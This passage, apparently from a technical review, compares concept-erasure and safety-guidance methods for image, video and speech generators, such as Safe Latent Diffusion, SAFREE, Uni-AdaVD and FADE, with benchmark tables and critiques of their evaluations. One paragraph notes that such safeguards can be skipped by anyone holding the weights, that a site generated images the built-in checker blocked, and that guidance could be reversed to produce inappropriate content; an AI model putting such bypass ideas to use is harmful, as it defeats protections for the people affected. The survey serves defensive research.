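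Using a negative prompt too early can add the object it was meant to remove. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps added glasses to a picture that would otherwise have had none. Ban and colleagues explain that on a plain background, subtracting an object's outline leaves a visible outline just as adding it does, and that later steps tend to continue in the same direction. To delete an object while keeping the background, they apply the negative prompt only from partway through generation.

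Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the empty prompt and add a third prediction, for a text S that lists unwanted content. Their default list has 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". The new prediction is

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon(z)+(1+w)\,[\varepsilon(z,c)-\varepsilon(z)-\gamma],\qquad \gamma=\mu\odot[\varepsilon(z,S)-\varepsilon(z)].$$

The factor μ has a separate value for every number in the prediction. It is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for S by a threshold λ or more. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to a cap of 1. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) therefore leaves alone the parts of the image where the prediction already points away from the unwanted content. SLD usually starts after a few warm-up steps so that the composition can form. A momentum term strengthens corrections that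 keep pointing in the same direction.

Schramowski and colleagues also collected the 4,703 risky prompts that Gandikota and colleagues later used. The prompts came from real users, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a word filter would miss nearly all of them. The table shows how often two image classifiers flagged the images generated from these prompts. FID was measured on images generated from ordinary captions.

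| Version | Warm-up steps | Threshold λ | Pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | not reported |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of pictures, so Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) may leave very little inappropriate content at its maximum setting. But only its two strongest settings remove more than a plain negative prompt does. SLD's main advantage is that users can choose how strongly to suppress a concept. For a prompt that would otherwise produce a nude, the medium setting tends to produce a person in a bikini, and the stronger settings a person in a dress.

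### Projecting the encoded prompt

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, correct the prompt before it reaches the image network. The operator lists phrases for the unwanted concept, and their encodings become the columns of a matrix C. The matrix

$$P_C=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

projects any vector onto the space that these columns span.

SAFREE first looks for the tokens that pull the prompt toward this space. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the space. Suppose the unwanted space is the horizontal axis and the prompt has the tokens (4, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 3). Leaving out the first token gives an average of (0, 3), at a distance of 3. Leaving out either of the others gives (2, 2), at a distance of 2. A token counts as a trigger if the distance without it is more than 1% above the average of the other distances, so only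 (4, 1) qualifies. SAFREE removes its horizontal part, which leaves (0, 1). It then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages, to keep it close to the prompt's original meaning.

The number of denoising steps that use the edited prompt depends on how much the projection changes it:

$$t'=10\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\big).$$

By this formula, a prompt that the projection barely changes gets five edited steps and one that it rotates by 90 degrees gets seven, a narrow range for an "adaptive" control. A final component weakens coarse image features that the edited prompt has strengthened.

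On one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, the attack success rate was 98.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 74.2% for SLD at its maximum setting and 38.4% for SAFREE. Most of SAFREE's reduction seems to come from finding the trigger tokens. With the other components turned off, Yoon and colleagues measured a rate of 41.7% when they projected those tokens and 43.0% when they replaced them with blanks. On a second set, blanks did better (51.2% against 59.7%), although ordinary pictures were slightly worse. SAFREE can also affect concepts related to its target. After it removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 35% of pictures instead of 95%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%.

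### Projecting the value vectors

AdaVD, introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, edits only the value vectors in cross-attention. It leaves the keys alone, so the layout of the picture mostly stays the same. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other architectures in *Uni-AdaVD*. They argue that attention values are an interface common to many visual generators, since U-Nets, diffusion transformers and autoregressive models all take in text through attention. In their experiment on FLUX, swapping the values between a prompt for a cat and a prompt for a dog changed the animal, while swapping the keys changed little.

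Let v be the value vector of one token in the user's prompt and v̂ the value vector of the target. The part of v that points along v̂ is its projection onto v̂, and subtracting it gives

$$v_R=v-\frac{\hat v\cdot v}{\hat v\cdot\hat v}\,\hat v .$$

The result is perpendicular to the target's vector. With several targets, the method first makes their vectors perpendicular to one another, so that it doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

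Nearly every token has some small component along v̂, and removing all of these would also change harmless prompts. Both methods therefore multiply the subtracted part by a factor that depends on the angle between the vectors:

$$v_R=v-\delta\,\frac{\hat v\cdot v}{\hat v\cdot\hat v}\,\hat v,\qquad \delta=\frac{s}{1+e^{-p(\cos(\hat v,v)-\epsilon)}} .$$

Here ϵ is a similarity threshold, s the greatest possible strength, and p the steepness of the change from weak to strong removal.

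In this example, the target is (1, 0), with s = 1, p = 10 and ϵ = 0.4. The token (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine with the target is 3/5 = 0.6. The factor is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and the first coordinate falls from 3 to 3 − 0.88 × 3 = 0.36. The token (1, 7) has a cosine of only 0.14 and a factor of 0.07, so it hardly changes. The last column also has ϵ = 0.4 but uses s = 2 and p = 100, the values Zhou and colleagues chose for named targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

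| Token | Cosine | Plain projection | s = 1, p = 10 | s = 2, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | (0, 4) | (0.36, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| (1, 7) | 0.14 | (0, 7) | (0.93, 7) | (1, 7) |

At p = 100 the factor is practically a switch, leaving tokens clearly below the threshold unchanged and applying the full strength to tokens clearly above it. With s = 2, the method reverses the target component, whereas projection would only remove it. For named targets in FLUX, Zhou and colleagues use s = 5, which would turn (3, 4) into (−12, 4). ESD's training target also goes past the neutral point.

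*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) writes the plain projection as multiplication by the matrix I − eeᵀ, where e is the target vector scaled to length 1. In a cross-attention layer, v is W_V times the encoded token, so an owner could multiply W_V by this matrix once and save the result. The plain projection is therefore equivalent to a closed-form weight edit. Including the factor δ prevents the projection from being saved into the weights this way because δ differs from token to token, much like the gate in Lyu and colleagues' SPM adapters.

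### Finding the target in CLIP and T5

The formula uses one vector v̂ to represent the target, but a text encoder turns even "Van Gogh" into a sequence of vectors. The best way to get one vector from that sequence depends on how the encoder shares information between tokens.

In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "Gogh" includes information from "Van", but not the other way around. Wang and colleagues therefore copy the vector for the last word of the target's name to every position except the start marker. Zhou and colleagues found that this doesn't suit every target. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, setting the values of the content words to zero removed Snoopy, but for nudity it was more effective to zero the end-of-text tokens. A prompt can imply nudity without a word that names it, and the implication builds up toward the end of the sequence.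 For such implicit targets, Uni-AdaVD averages the vectors from the last subject word through the end marker.

FLUX gets its text tokens from T5, in which each token attends to the tokens before and after it. Information about the target therefore spreads over the whole sequence, and zeroing values did not reliably remove it in either test. For T5, Uni-AdaVD averages all the target's tokens except padding and end markers, whether the target is named or implicit.

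### Tests on FLUX

Joint attention offers more places to intervene than cross-attention, because the image tokens have keys and values too. Zhou and colleagues compared these places by removing Snoopy from FLUX. A lower CLIP score for Snoopy means stronger removal, and a lower FID means pictures of other animals changed less. The CLIP score before removal was 28.1.

| What the edit changes | Snoopy, CLIP score | Dogs, FID | Cats, FID |
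|---|---|---|---|
| text keys | 27.1 | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| **text values** | **20.1** | **9.3** | **16.4** |
| text keys and values | 20.0 | 78.2 | 88.4 |
| image keys | 24.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 |
| image values | 23.9 | 161.6 | 204.0 |
| image keys and values | 26.5 | 94.5 | 120.5 |

Editing the text keys as well as the text values barely improves removal and does far more damage. Editing the image values can destroy the picture. The method therefore edits only the text values, and in FLUX it does so only in the 19 dual-stream blocks, where text and image still have separate values. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a condensed summary of the prompt to scale and shift its activations. This summary is not a value vector, so the method doesn't change it, and some information about the target concept can bypass the edit.

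The threshold matters nearly as much. Prompts for Snoopy resemble the target vector more than prompts for Mickey Mouse do, but the similarities and the gap between them vary from block to block. Zhou and colleagues set each block's threshold according to this gap. When they used 0.5 for every block instead, Snoopy's CLIP score rose from 20.1 to 25.0 and the FID for dogs rose from 9.3 to 34.6. They tried only one fixed value in this comparison, so a better one might narrow the difference.

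They also varied the denoising steps at which the edit runs. Editing during the first 6 of 30 steps removed Snoopy whether or not the edit continued afterwards, while starting after step 6 didn't reliably remove him. The evidence is a set of sample pictures without measurements and, like the other FLUX comparisons, covers only Snoopy. The result fits what Ban and colleagues found about negative prompts, even though the advice on timing is the opposite. A negative prompt works only once there is something to cancel, but a value edit changes the request itself, so it has to be applied before the subject is determined.

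### Settings for each model

Zhou and colleagues applied the same formula to several image and video generators, and related methods steer the activations of speech models. For each new visual model, someone still has to choose:

- the attention layers to edit, leaving out self-attention and, in video models, attention between frames
- in joint attention, the part of the value sequence that comes from the text
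- how to build the target vector, which depends on the text encoder and, for CLIP, on whether the target is named or implicit
- which positions to skip, such as CLIP's start marker
- the threshold ϵ, either one for the whole model or one per layer
- the strength s
- the steepness p, which was 100 in every model
- for diffusion models, the steps at which the edit runs (the first 6 of 30 for images, the first 40 for video).

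The next table gives the published thresholds and strengths. ZeroScopeT2V and CogVideoX generate video.

| Model | Values edited | Threshold, named / implicit | Strength, named / implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | cross-attention | 0.93 / 0.43 | 2 / 1 |
| ZeroScopeT2V | cross-attention | 0.93 / 0.43 | 2 / 1 |
| Switti | cross-attention | 0.9 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | text part of joint attention | per layer | 2 / 1 |
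| FLUX | text part, dual-stream blocks | per layer | 5 / 2 |
| CogVideoX | text part of joint attention | per layer | 4 / 1 |

The settings don't suit every target either. In FLUX, a strength of 5 left traces of the pencil-sketch style, so Zhou and colleagues raised it to 8. For one nudity prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they raised it from 1 to 1.5. But none of these choices involves training, so moving to another model takes much less work than retraining its conditioning networks as Kong and Chaudhuri did.

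### An optional step

The main objection to all these methods is that anyone who has the model's weights can skip the suppression step, and people do skip such safeguards. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image website Lexica prompts that Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker was known to block, and Lexica generated the images, apparently without restriction. They also warn that someone could reverse the direction of their guidance to generate mostly inappropriate content.

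An operator that leaves the weights unchanged doesn't have this problem, and its block can be removed at any time. It also takes little time to set up. Wang and colleagues removed ten concepts and generated ten pictures in 22 seconds with AdaVD, compared with 14 seconds for SLD and 544 for MACE. But the operator adds computation to every picture. AdaVD took 1.8 seconds per picture and MACE 0.9, so by these figures MACE takes less total time after about 590 pictures. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, SAFREE and SLD each took about 45% longer per picture than a model edited with UCE.

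Another argument for the value-space methods is that they barely change the output for other prompts, and the evidence for this is good for named characters. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results after removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Snoopy's CLIP score was 28.5 before the removal.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, FID | Dogs, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 23.7 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
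| SLD | 27.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| SPM | 23.9 | 33.1 | 19.6 |
| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 | 43.3 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

Mickey Mouse's cosine similarity with Snoopy is about 0.65, well below the threshold of 0.93, so AdaVD leaves Mickey almost unchanged. Removing nudity requires a threshold of 0.43, which many more harmless tokens exceed. When Zhou and colleagues removed nudity from the same model, the FID on ordinary captions was 17.2 with Uni-AdaVD, about the same as SLD's 17.4. Uni-AdaVD removed far more nudity than SLD, but it did not leave the images for other prompts almost unchanged.

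## The same methods tested on several image and video architectures

Uni-AdaVD needs different settings for each model, so running on many models doesn't prove that it works equally well on all of them. Zhou and colleagues also tested how well older methods removed nudity from the same models. Their results come closer than any others to a controlled test of whether a removal method stays as effective on a different architecture. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 (a U-Net), FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (transformers with joint attention), and Switti (which builds an image scale by scale).

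### Removing nudity from four image models

The prompts came from I2P, a collection of risky prompts by Schramowski and colleagues. NudeNet checked the images at a confidence threshold of 0.6, and every method started from the same noise. The table gives the remaining detections, followed by the corresponding reduction. A dash means the combination was not run.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti |
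|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 406 | 460 | 351 | 86 |
| ESD | 83 (80%) | 375 (18%) | 194 (45%) | – |
| Concept Ablation | 269 (34%) | 371 (19%) | 212 (40%) | – |
| SPM | 123 (70%) | 328 (29%) | 231 (34%) | 59 (31%) |
| UCE | 56 (86%) | 162 (65%) | 131 (63%) | 48 (44%) |
| RECE | 39 (90%) | 154 (67%) | 109 (69%) | – |
| SAFREE | 58 (86%) | 166 (64%) | 79 (77%) | 54 (37%) |
| AdaVD | 95 (77%) | 291 (37%) | 72 (79%) | 60 (30%) |
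| Uni-AdaVD | 26 (94%) | 146 (68%) | 60 (83%) | 31 (64%) |
| EraseAnything | – | 126 (73%) | 40 (89%) | – |

Every method did worse on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, by about 60 percentage points for ESD and 25 for Uni-AdaVD. The ranking changed less than the scores. Of the methods Zhou and colleagues ran on both models, the best four on Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept their order on FLUX, while ESD fell from fifth of eight to last.

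Knowing that a model is a transformer with joint attention doesn't help much in predicting how well a removal method will work on it. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both fit that description, but AdaVD removed 37% of detections from FLUX and 79% from Stable Diffusion 3.

The next table shows FID on ordinary captions (lower is better).

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti |
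|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17.7 | 31.1 | 47.2 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 17.2 | 21.5 | 30.7 | – |
| SPM | 20.0 | 24.4 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| UCE | 17.6 | 27.0 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| RECE | 21.3 | 28.3 | 44.2 | – |
| SAFREE | 21.1 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| AdaVD | 11.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 17.2 | 24.2 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| EraseAnything | – | 30.6 | 41.9 | – |

Concept Ablation has the best scores on the two transformers, probably because it changes so little there. Uni-AdaVD comes second on both and first on Switti. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because the models produce different pictures to begin with. A second measure, SSIM, compares the layout of two pictures and gives 100 if they are identical. Uni-AdaVD scored between 61 and 74 on the three diffusion models but only 36 on Switti, where the other methods scored even lower. The pictures still matched their captions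 about as well as before (a CLIP score of 23.6 both times), so harmless prompts gave different but acceptable pictures.

EraseAnything, built for FLUX, removed more nudity than the more general Uni-AdaVD on both transformers, but its FID was somewhat worse. The difference in damage was far larger when the target was Snoopy. On Stable Diffusion 3, the FID for pictures of dogs was 198 after EraseAnything and 5.7 after Uni-AdaVD.

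### What the totals count

Zhou and colleagues also list detections for eight body parts, but these don't add up to the totals they report. For unedited FLUX, the parts sum to 857 and the total is 460. The total most likely counts pictures with at least one detection, since one picture can show several parts. This is consistent with every row, where the total is no larger than the sum of the parts and no smaller than the largest part.

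The choice affects the ranking. With the parts added up, RECE (213) and UCE (230) do slightly better on FLUX than Uni-AdaVD, which ties with SAFREE at 233. The parts also include armpits, bellies and feet. Armpits alone make up 362 of the 857 detections on unedited FLUX, so a person in a sleeveless top may count as nudity. Counting only exposed female breasts gives a different picture:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 | Switti |
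|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 177 | 64 | 18 |
| ESD | 24 | 132 | 69 | – |
| UCE | 11 | 46 | 55 | 14 |
| SAFREE | 20 | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 5 | 44 | 33 | 11 |
| EraseAnything | – | 35 | 10 | – |

On Stable Diffusion 3, UCE's reduction falls from 63% to 14%, Uni-AdaVD's falls from 83% to 48%, and ESD's count goes up. EraseAnything's reductions remain much larger, at 80% on FLUX and 84% on Stable Diffusion 3.

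The Switti figures are also small. If the totals vary the way random counts do, the gap between Uni-AdaVD's 31 and UCE's 48 is just under two standard errors, and the gap between UCE's 48 and SAFREE's 54 could easily be chance.

### Other targets and the fairness of the test

Nudity is only one target, but Zhou and colleagues tested others on some of the same models. They used Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, to score seven categories that include hate, violence and self-harm. The average share of flagged pictures fell as follows:

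| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 55% | 17% |
| UCE | 62% | 15% |
| SAFREE | 74% | 21% |
| Uni-AdaVD | 81% | 36% |

So these methods lost even more of their effect on FLUX with broad categories than with nudity.

The results for Snoopy are less regular. ESD barely reduced nudity on FLUX, but it removed Snoopy almost as well as Uni-AdaVD did, lowering the CLIP score from 28.1 to 20.9, compared with 20.1 for Uni-AdaVD. UCE had no effect on Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 3 (28.5 before and after). On Switti, UCE did remove Snoopy, but it also lowered the score for Mickey Mouse from 26.7 to 21.3. How well a method transfers depends on the target as well as the model, so a single percentage per method is misleading.

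The comparison also involves a conflict of interest, because the people who ran the older methods were promoting a new one. They chose Uni-AdaVD's strength for each model and its thresholds for individual layers, but ran the older methods mostly with the default settings from their official code, most of which were developed on U-Nets. Such adjustments can make a large difference. AdaVD uses the same projection as Uni-AdaVD, without the thresholds for each layer or the special treatment of T5, and it removed 37% of detections on FLUX, compared with 68% for Uni-AdaVD. UCE or ESD might improve as much with similar tuning.

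Zhou and colleagues also omitted from the transfer test the methods that removed the most nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SalUn reduced nudity detections to 5 on that model, but with an FID of 48. Two newer fine-tuning methods, ReCARE and STEREO, reduced them to 11 and 12, with an FID of about 26. How these methods would perform on a transformer remains open. For two other image models, PixArt-Σ and Infinity-2B, Zhou and colleagues show only sample pictures of Uni-AdaVD's results.

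### Moving to video

For video, Zhou and colleagues compared Uni-AdaVD with SAFREE and VideoEraser on ZeroScope, a U-Net with cross-attention, and CogVideoX, a transformer with joint attention. VideoEraser is designed for video and adjusts the encoded prompt and the guidance during generation. The prompts came from SafeSora, a collection for testing the safety of video generators. The table shows the percentage of violations.

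| Model and method | Animal abuse | Racism | Sexual content | Terrorism | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroScope, unedited | 47.0 | 52.2 | 21.4 | 76.0 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| VideoEraser | 21.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| SAFREE | 21.3 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 44.0 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 13.4 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 36.0 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| CogVideoX, unedited | 26.2 | 56.6 | 28.8 | 72.0 | 63.3 | 49.4 |
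| VideoEraser | 16.9 | 18.3 | 4.7 | 32.0 | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| SAFREE | 16.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 36.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 13.9 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 28.0 | 23.5 | 16.2 |

Uni-AdaVD cut the average by 67% on both models, and SAFREE cut it by 58% on both. The drop in effectiveness between a U-Net and a joint-attention transformer seen with images therefore did not appear here. However, every percentage for terrorism is a multiple of four, which would fit a sample of only 25 videos, and the difference between 28% and 36% would then be two videos. Zhou and colleagues also give no measure of preservation for video, so a method could have scored best even if it ruined every clip.

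In a harsher test in *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues applied four settings of three image methods directly to Wan2.1, a video transformer. Wan2.1 receives the prompt through cross-attention, so it has exactly the matrices that UCE and MACE are designed to edit. Each method was used to remove a set of everyday objects from one model, and an image classifier then checked every frame for nine of them. FVD is the video counterpart of FID.

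| Method | Object still present | Reduction | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | – | 147 |
| UCE | 71.6% | 8% | 181 |
| ESD-x | 66.4% | 15% | 221 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7% | 16% | 216 |
| ESD-u | 63.5% | 18% | 254 |
| MACE | 54.0% | 31% | 210 |
| SAFREE | 52.6% | 32% | 213 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5% | 80% | 203 |
| FADE | 4.9% | 94% | 159 |

A matching architecture is evidently not enough. A whole set of objects is a hard test for ESD, which in its original form removes one concept at a time, but UCE and MACE were intended for long lists. Careless porting probably doesn't fully explain the results either, because FADE's own first stage, a version of UCE adapted to video, also left the objects largely visible when used by itself.

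FADE gets most of its effect from a second stage, which trains a small adapter on the feed-forward layers for each target. Training each adapter takes about four hours on one graphics card. A router compares the words in each prompt with the target names and switches on the matching adapters. Anyone who has the weights could leave out this router, as they could SPM's gate.

FADE was then moved to three more models with the same training settings. Only the router's thresholds changed, and an automatic rule set them.

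| Model | How it takes in the prompt | Objects removed, FADE | Rise in FVD, FADE | Objects removed, VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion weights | cross-attention | 94% | 8% | 81% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion weights | cross-attention | 92% | 14% | 76% |
| CogVideoX-2B | joint attention, shared weights | 92% | 8% | 78% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | joint attention, separate weights | 87% | 17% | 79% |

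This is better evidence of generality than the four-model image test, because nobody adjusted the training by hand for each model. In CogVideoX, text and video share key and value matrices, so the first stage also changes how the model processes video. Even so, its FVD rose only slightly more than that of the small Wan2.1 model (8.4% compared with 7.8%). HunyuanVideo-1.5 did worst on both measures, even though it keeps separate weights for text.

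### Conflicting results for the same method

T2VUnlearning fine-tunes a video model with a target like ESD's, adding varied prompts, masks that locate the concept and a penalty for changing other concepts. In the Wan2.1 test it removed only 16% of object appearances. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, measured larger reductions with the same method, 60% on Wan2.2 and 87% on CogVideoX-2B. Part of the gap may come from the number of objects removed at once.

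Xie and colleagues also found that the high figure on CogVideoX-2B came with a drop in image quality from 0.55 to 0.39, compared with a small drop from 0.69 to 0.67 on Wan2.2. The worst case was the garbage truck, where the share of frames in which the classifier detected one fell from 79% to zero. Image quality fell from 0.62 to 0.23, so the classifier may have missed trucks partly because the images were so degraded. *EraseAnything++* describes a similar fault, in which the main subject of the video disappears along with the target. Both accounts come from developers of competing methods.

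### What time adds

A video can pass a test on average and still show the target for a moment. FADE's developers call this frame reactivation and measure it with

$$\text{gap}=\max_f s_f-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f,$$

where s_f is the judge's confidence that frame f contains the target and F is the number of frames. Suppose that a church is plainly visible in 4 frames of an 81-frame clip and absent from the rest. The average is 4.9%, which looks like a success, but the maximum is 100% and the gap is 95 percentage points.

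To reduce the gap, FADE's adapters include a part whose strength varies with the frame and the denoising step, and training puts extra weight on the three worst frames. When the adapters treated all frames alike, the average presence of the objects fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but the gap grew from 2.7 to 8.5 points and FVD rose from 159 to 183. Judging by average presence alone would have favored the worse version. *FADE* reports the gap only for variants of FADE, so the claim that other methods let targets reappear is supported only by sample clips.

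Motion causes a separate problem because "parachute drifting" is encoded differently from "parachute". FADE's first stage therefore averages the encodings of the bare name and four phrases with movement. A removal method can also suppress movement along with the target. *EraseAnything++* reports that VideoEraser tends to produce nearly motionless clips in which the requested action never happens, and *FADE* reports near-static output from SAFREE. Xie and colleagues measured the smoothness of motion, and FADE's developers measured smoothness and flicker. These common scores are poor at detecting lost movement because a still clip is perfectly smooth and has no flicker.

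To keep the removal consistent across a video, EraseAnything++ first removes the target from selected reference frames, then carries the change through the layers that connect frames. This should help against drift, but a target may also first appear late in a video, for instance when the camera turns toward a church, and short clips leave little time for that. Zhou and colleagues generated 16 frames per video, and FADE's tests used up to 81, so their results provide little evidence about videos that last several minutes.

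### Choosing the layer

Xie and colleagues argue that methods fail to transfer partly because people edit the wrong layer. Their method, CLEAR, works on the text encoder, a version of T5 in both of their models, and leaves the video network alone. It starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a stunt performer with and without a parachute. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a mixture of a few features out of a very large set, learns which features belong to the target. During generation, CLEAR subtracts them at one layer:

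$$h'=h-\gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}(f\odot m).$$

Here h is the activation and f its features. Each feature has a weight m between 0 and 1, which is low if the feature is also active without the target. W_dec turns features back into activations, and γ sets the strength.

CLEAR finds the layer by weighting all 24 equally at first, then gradually giving more weight to those where the target's features stand out from the shared ones. On Wan2.2 it selected block 2 for the English springer, block 6 for the parachute and block 18 for nudity. The average share of frames containing the target object fell from 62% to 13% on Wan2.2 and from 56% to 7% on CogVideoX-2B.

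The evidence that each concept has its own right layer is mixed. Xie and colleagues also tried every fourth block by hand, and the best of these suppressed all three targets more than CLEAR's choice did. For nudity, the hand-picked block 16 left it in 4.2% of frames, compared with 10.9% for CLEAR's block 18, but image quality was much lower. Xie and colleagues report 32.9% for the same block in a separate comparison of layers and don't explain the difference. Raising the strength, γ, from 8 to 12 cut nudity from 28% to 3% of frames but halved the match between video and prompt. Xie and colleagues say that the best layer also changes from model to model, but their measurements only compare concepts within Wan2.2's encoder. When moving a method to a new model, it is worth searching for the layer again, even for a concept that worked elsewhere.

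### Methods presented as working for images and video

*EraseAnything++* extends EraseAnything to video and changes how training balances removal against preservation. Let g_e be the gradient of the removal loss and g_p that of the preservation loss. If a step along g_e would harm preservation by more than a tolerance ε, the method corrects it:

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right).$$

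If g_e = (3, −2), g_p = (0, 1) and ε = 0.5, the dot product of the two gradients is −2, so an uncorrected step would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 2. The formula gives λ = 1.5 and d = (3, −0.5), which keeps the first component, where the step does not affect preservation, and limits the rate to 0.5. With ε = 0, the second component of d would be zero, and training could stall when the two gradients point in opposite directions. EraseAnything++ saves computation by adjusting λ gradually during training, so each step needs only one backward pass through the network.

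This rule could apply to any model that gradient descent can train, but the rest of the method is more specific. It penalises attention to the target's words, so it needs attention maps in which those words can be located. It also uses a language model to generate unrelated concepts to protect, because similarity scores on T5's encodings are unreliable for choosing them. Its main test models, FLUX for images and Open-Sora for video, are both flow-matching transformers, so the claim to cover images and video doesn't extend to U-Nets or autoregressive models.

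ICE, by Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, uses a closed-form method and is also meant for both images and video. *FADE* describes it as a one-shot edit of the weights that treats every frame alike, and notes that ICE's tests cover a single target or category at a time.

### Evidence for a model nobody has tested

To check whether one of these methods will work on a new generator, it makes sense to start with a test that removes nothing. The generator's owner lists every route by which the prompt reaches the image or video, then swaps the signal on one route at a time between two prompts, as Zhou and colleagues did on FLUX with a cat and a dog. If swapping a route that the method ignores changes the animal, the method will probably leave part of the target in place. The Wan2.1 results show that a method can pass this test and still not work, but failing it is a good reason to look for another method.

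Testing a method on a new architecture requires porting it, and poor results could be the fault of either the port or the method. The port should first reproduce the published result on the original model. Its settings for the new model should come from a fixed rule, as FADE's router thresholds do, or from prompts that the final test doesn't use. Any older method in the comparison should get the same amount of tuning.

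The targets should include at least a named character, a style and something diffuse like nudity, because UCE on Stable Diffusion 3 would pass or fail depending on which one was tested. For each target, the report should give the number of prompts, the detections before and after removal in each category, and the damage to closely related concepts, measured by comparing outputs from the same starting noise. There also have to be enough detections before removal. With 400 instead of Switti's 86, reductions of 64% and 44% would leave 144 and 224, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For video, the report should also give the worst frame, the amount of movement and the length of the clips.

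The best way to test whether a method is general is to try it on an architecture that played no part in its development. The developers would first settle the method and its rules on other architectures and state the reduction they expect, and a group with no method of its own would then run the test. None of the comparisons above did this. FADE comes closest, since it used the same training settings on four models, but its developers chose the models and ran the tests themselves. Even a good result would mainly support predictions for models that take in the prompt the same way, and the gap between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 suggests that those predictions also need a wide margin of error.

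## Voices, sounds and music

The image and video models above take text, so a removal method can start from the target's name. A zero-shot text-to-speech model instead takes the voice from an audio clip, and can copy the voices of people it never heard in training.

Kim and colleagues found that deleting a person's recordings from the training data does little to stop a model from copying that person's voice. They trained VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, a collection of about 50,000 hours of English speech, and then trained another copy from scratch without ten of the speakers. When they gave each model clips of those ten people, the speaker similarity between clip and output was 0.708 for the first model and 0.687 for the second. The second model still copies all ten voices, even though it meets the strict standard for unlearning because it was never trained on those speakers.

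### Random voices as the replacement

A removed voice needs a replacement, and a fixed one carries a risk. If the model simply shifted the pitch of a forbidden voice, a user could shift it back. Kim and colleagues therefore chose random voices. Their method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), relies on the fact that VoiceBox invents a voice when it gets a text without a clip, and that the invented voice depends on the starting noise. With θ for the original model, θ′ for the edited one, x_f for a clip of a removed speaker and y for the text, the goal is

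$$\theta'(x_f,\,y)\approx\theta(y).$$

This is Kong and Chaudhuri's goal again, with "no clip" as the replacement conditional. Their DiffWave experiment used one particular woman's voice instead.

In each training step for a removed speaker, a frozen copy of the original model generates speech from the text in a random voice. The edited model is given the speaker's clip and the same text, and learns to produce the random voice. The original model has to generate this target because VoiceBox's text input assigns a speech sound to every frame, so the replacement must have the same timing as the original recording. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), which joins real recordings of two people and trains the model to fill in the second. This gives the model context on only one side of the gap, while VoiceBox normally uses both. For all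 other speakers, training continues with the ordinary loss, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for the removal loss.

The table shows the results for ten removed speakers. The kept speakers come from LibriSpeech, another collection, and VoiceBox had not trained on them.

| Method | Similarity, removed | Similarity, kept | Word error rate, removed | Word error rate, kept | spk-ZRF, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
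| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.846 |
| Further training on other speakers | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.853 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 0.842 |
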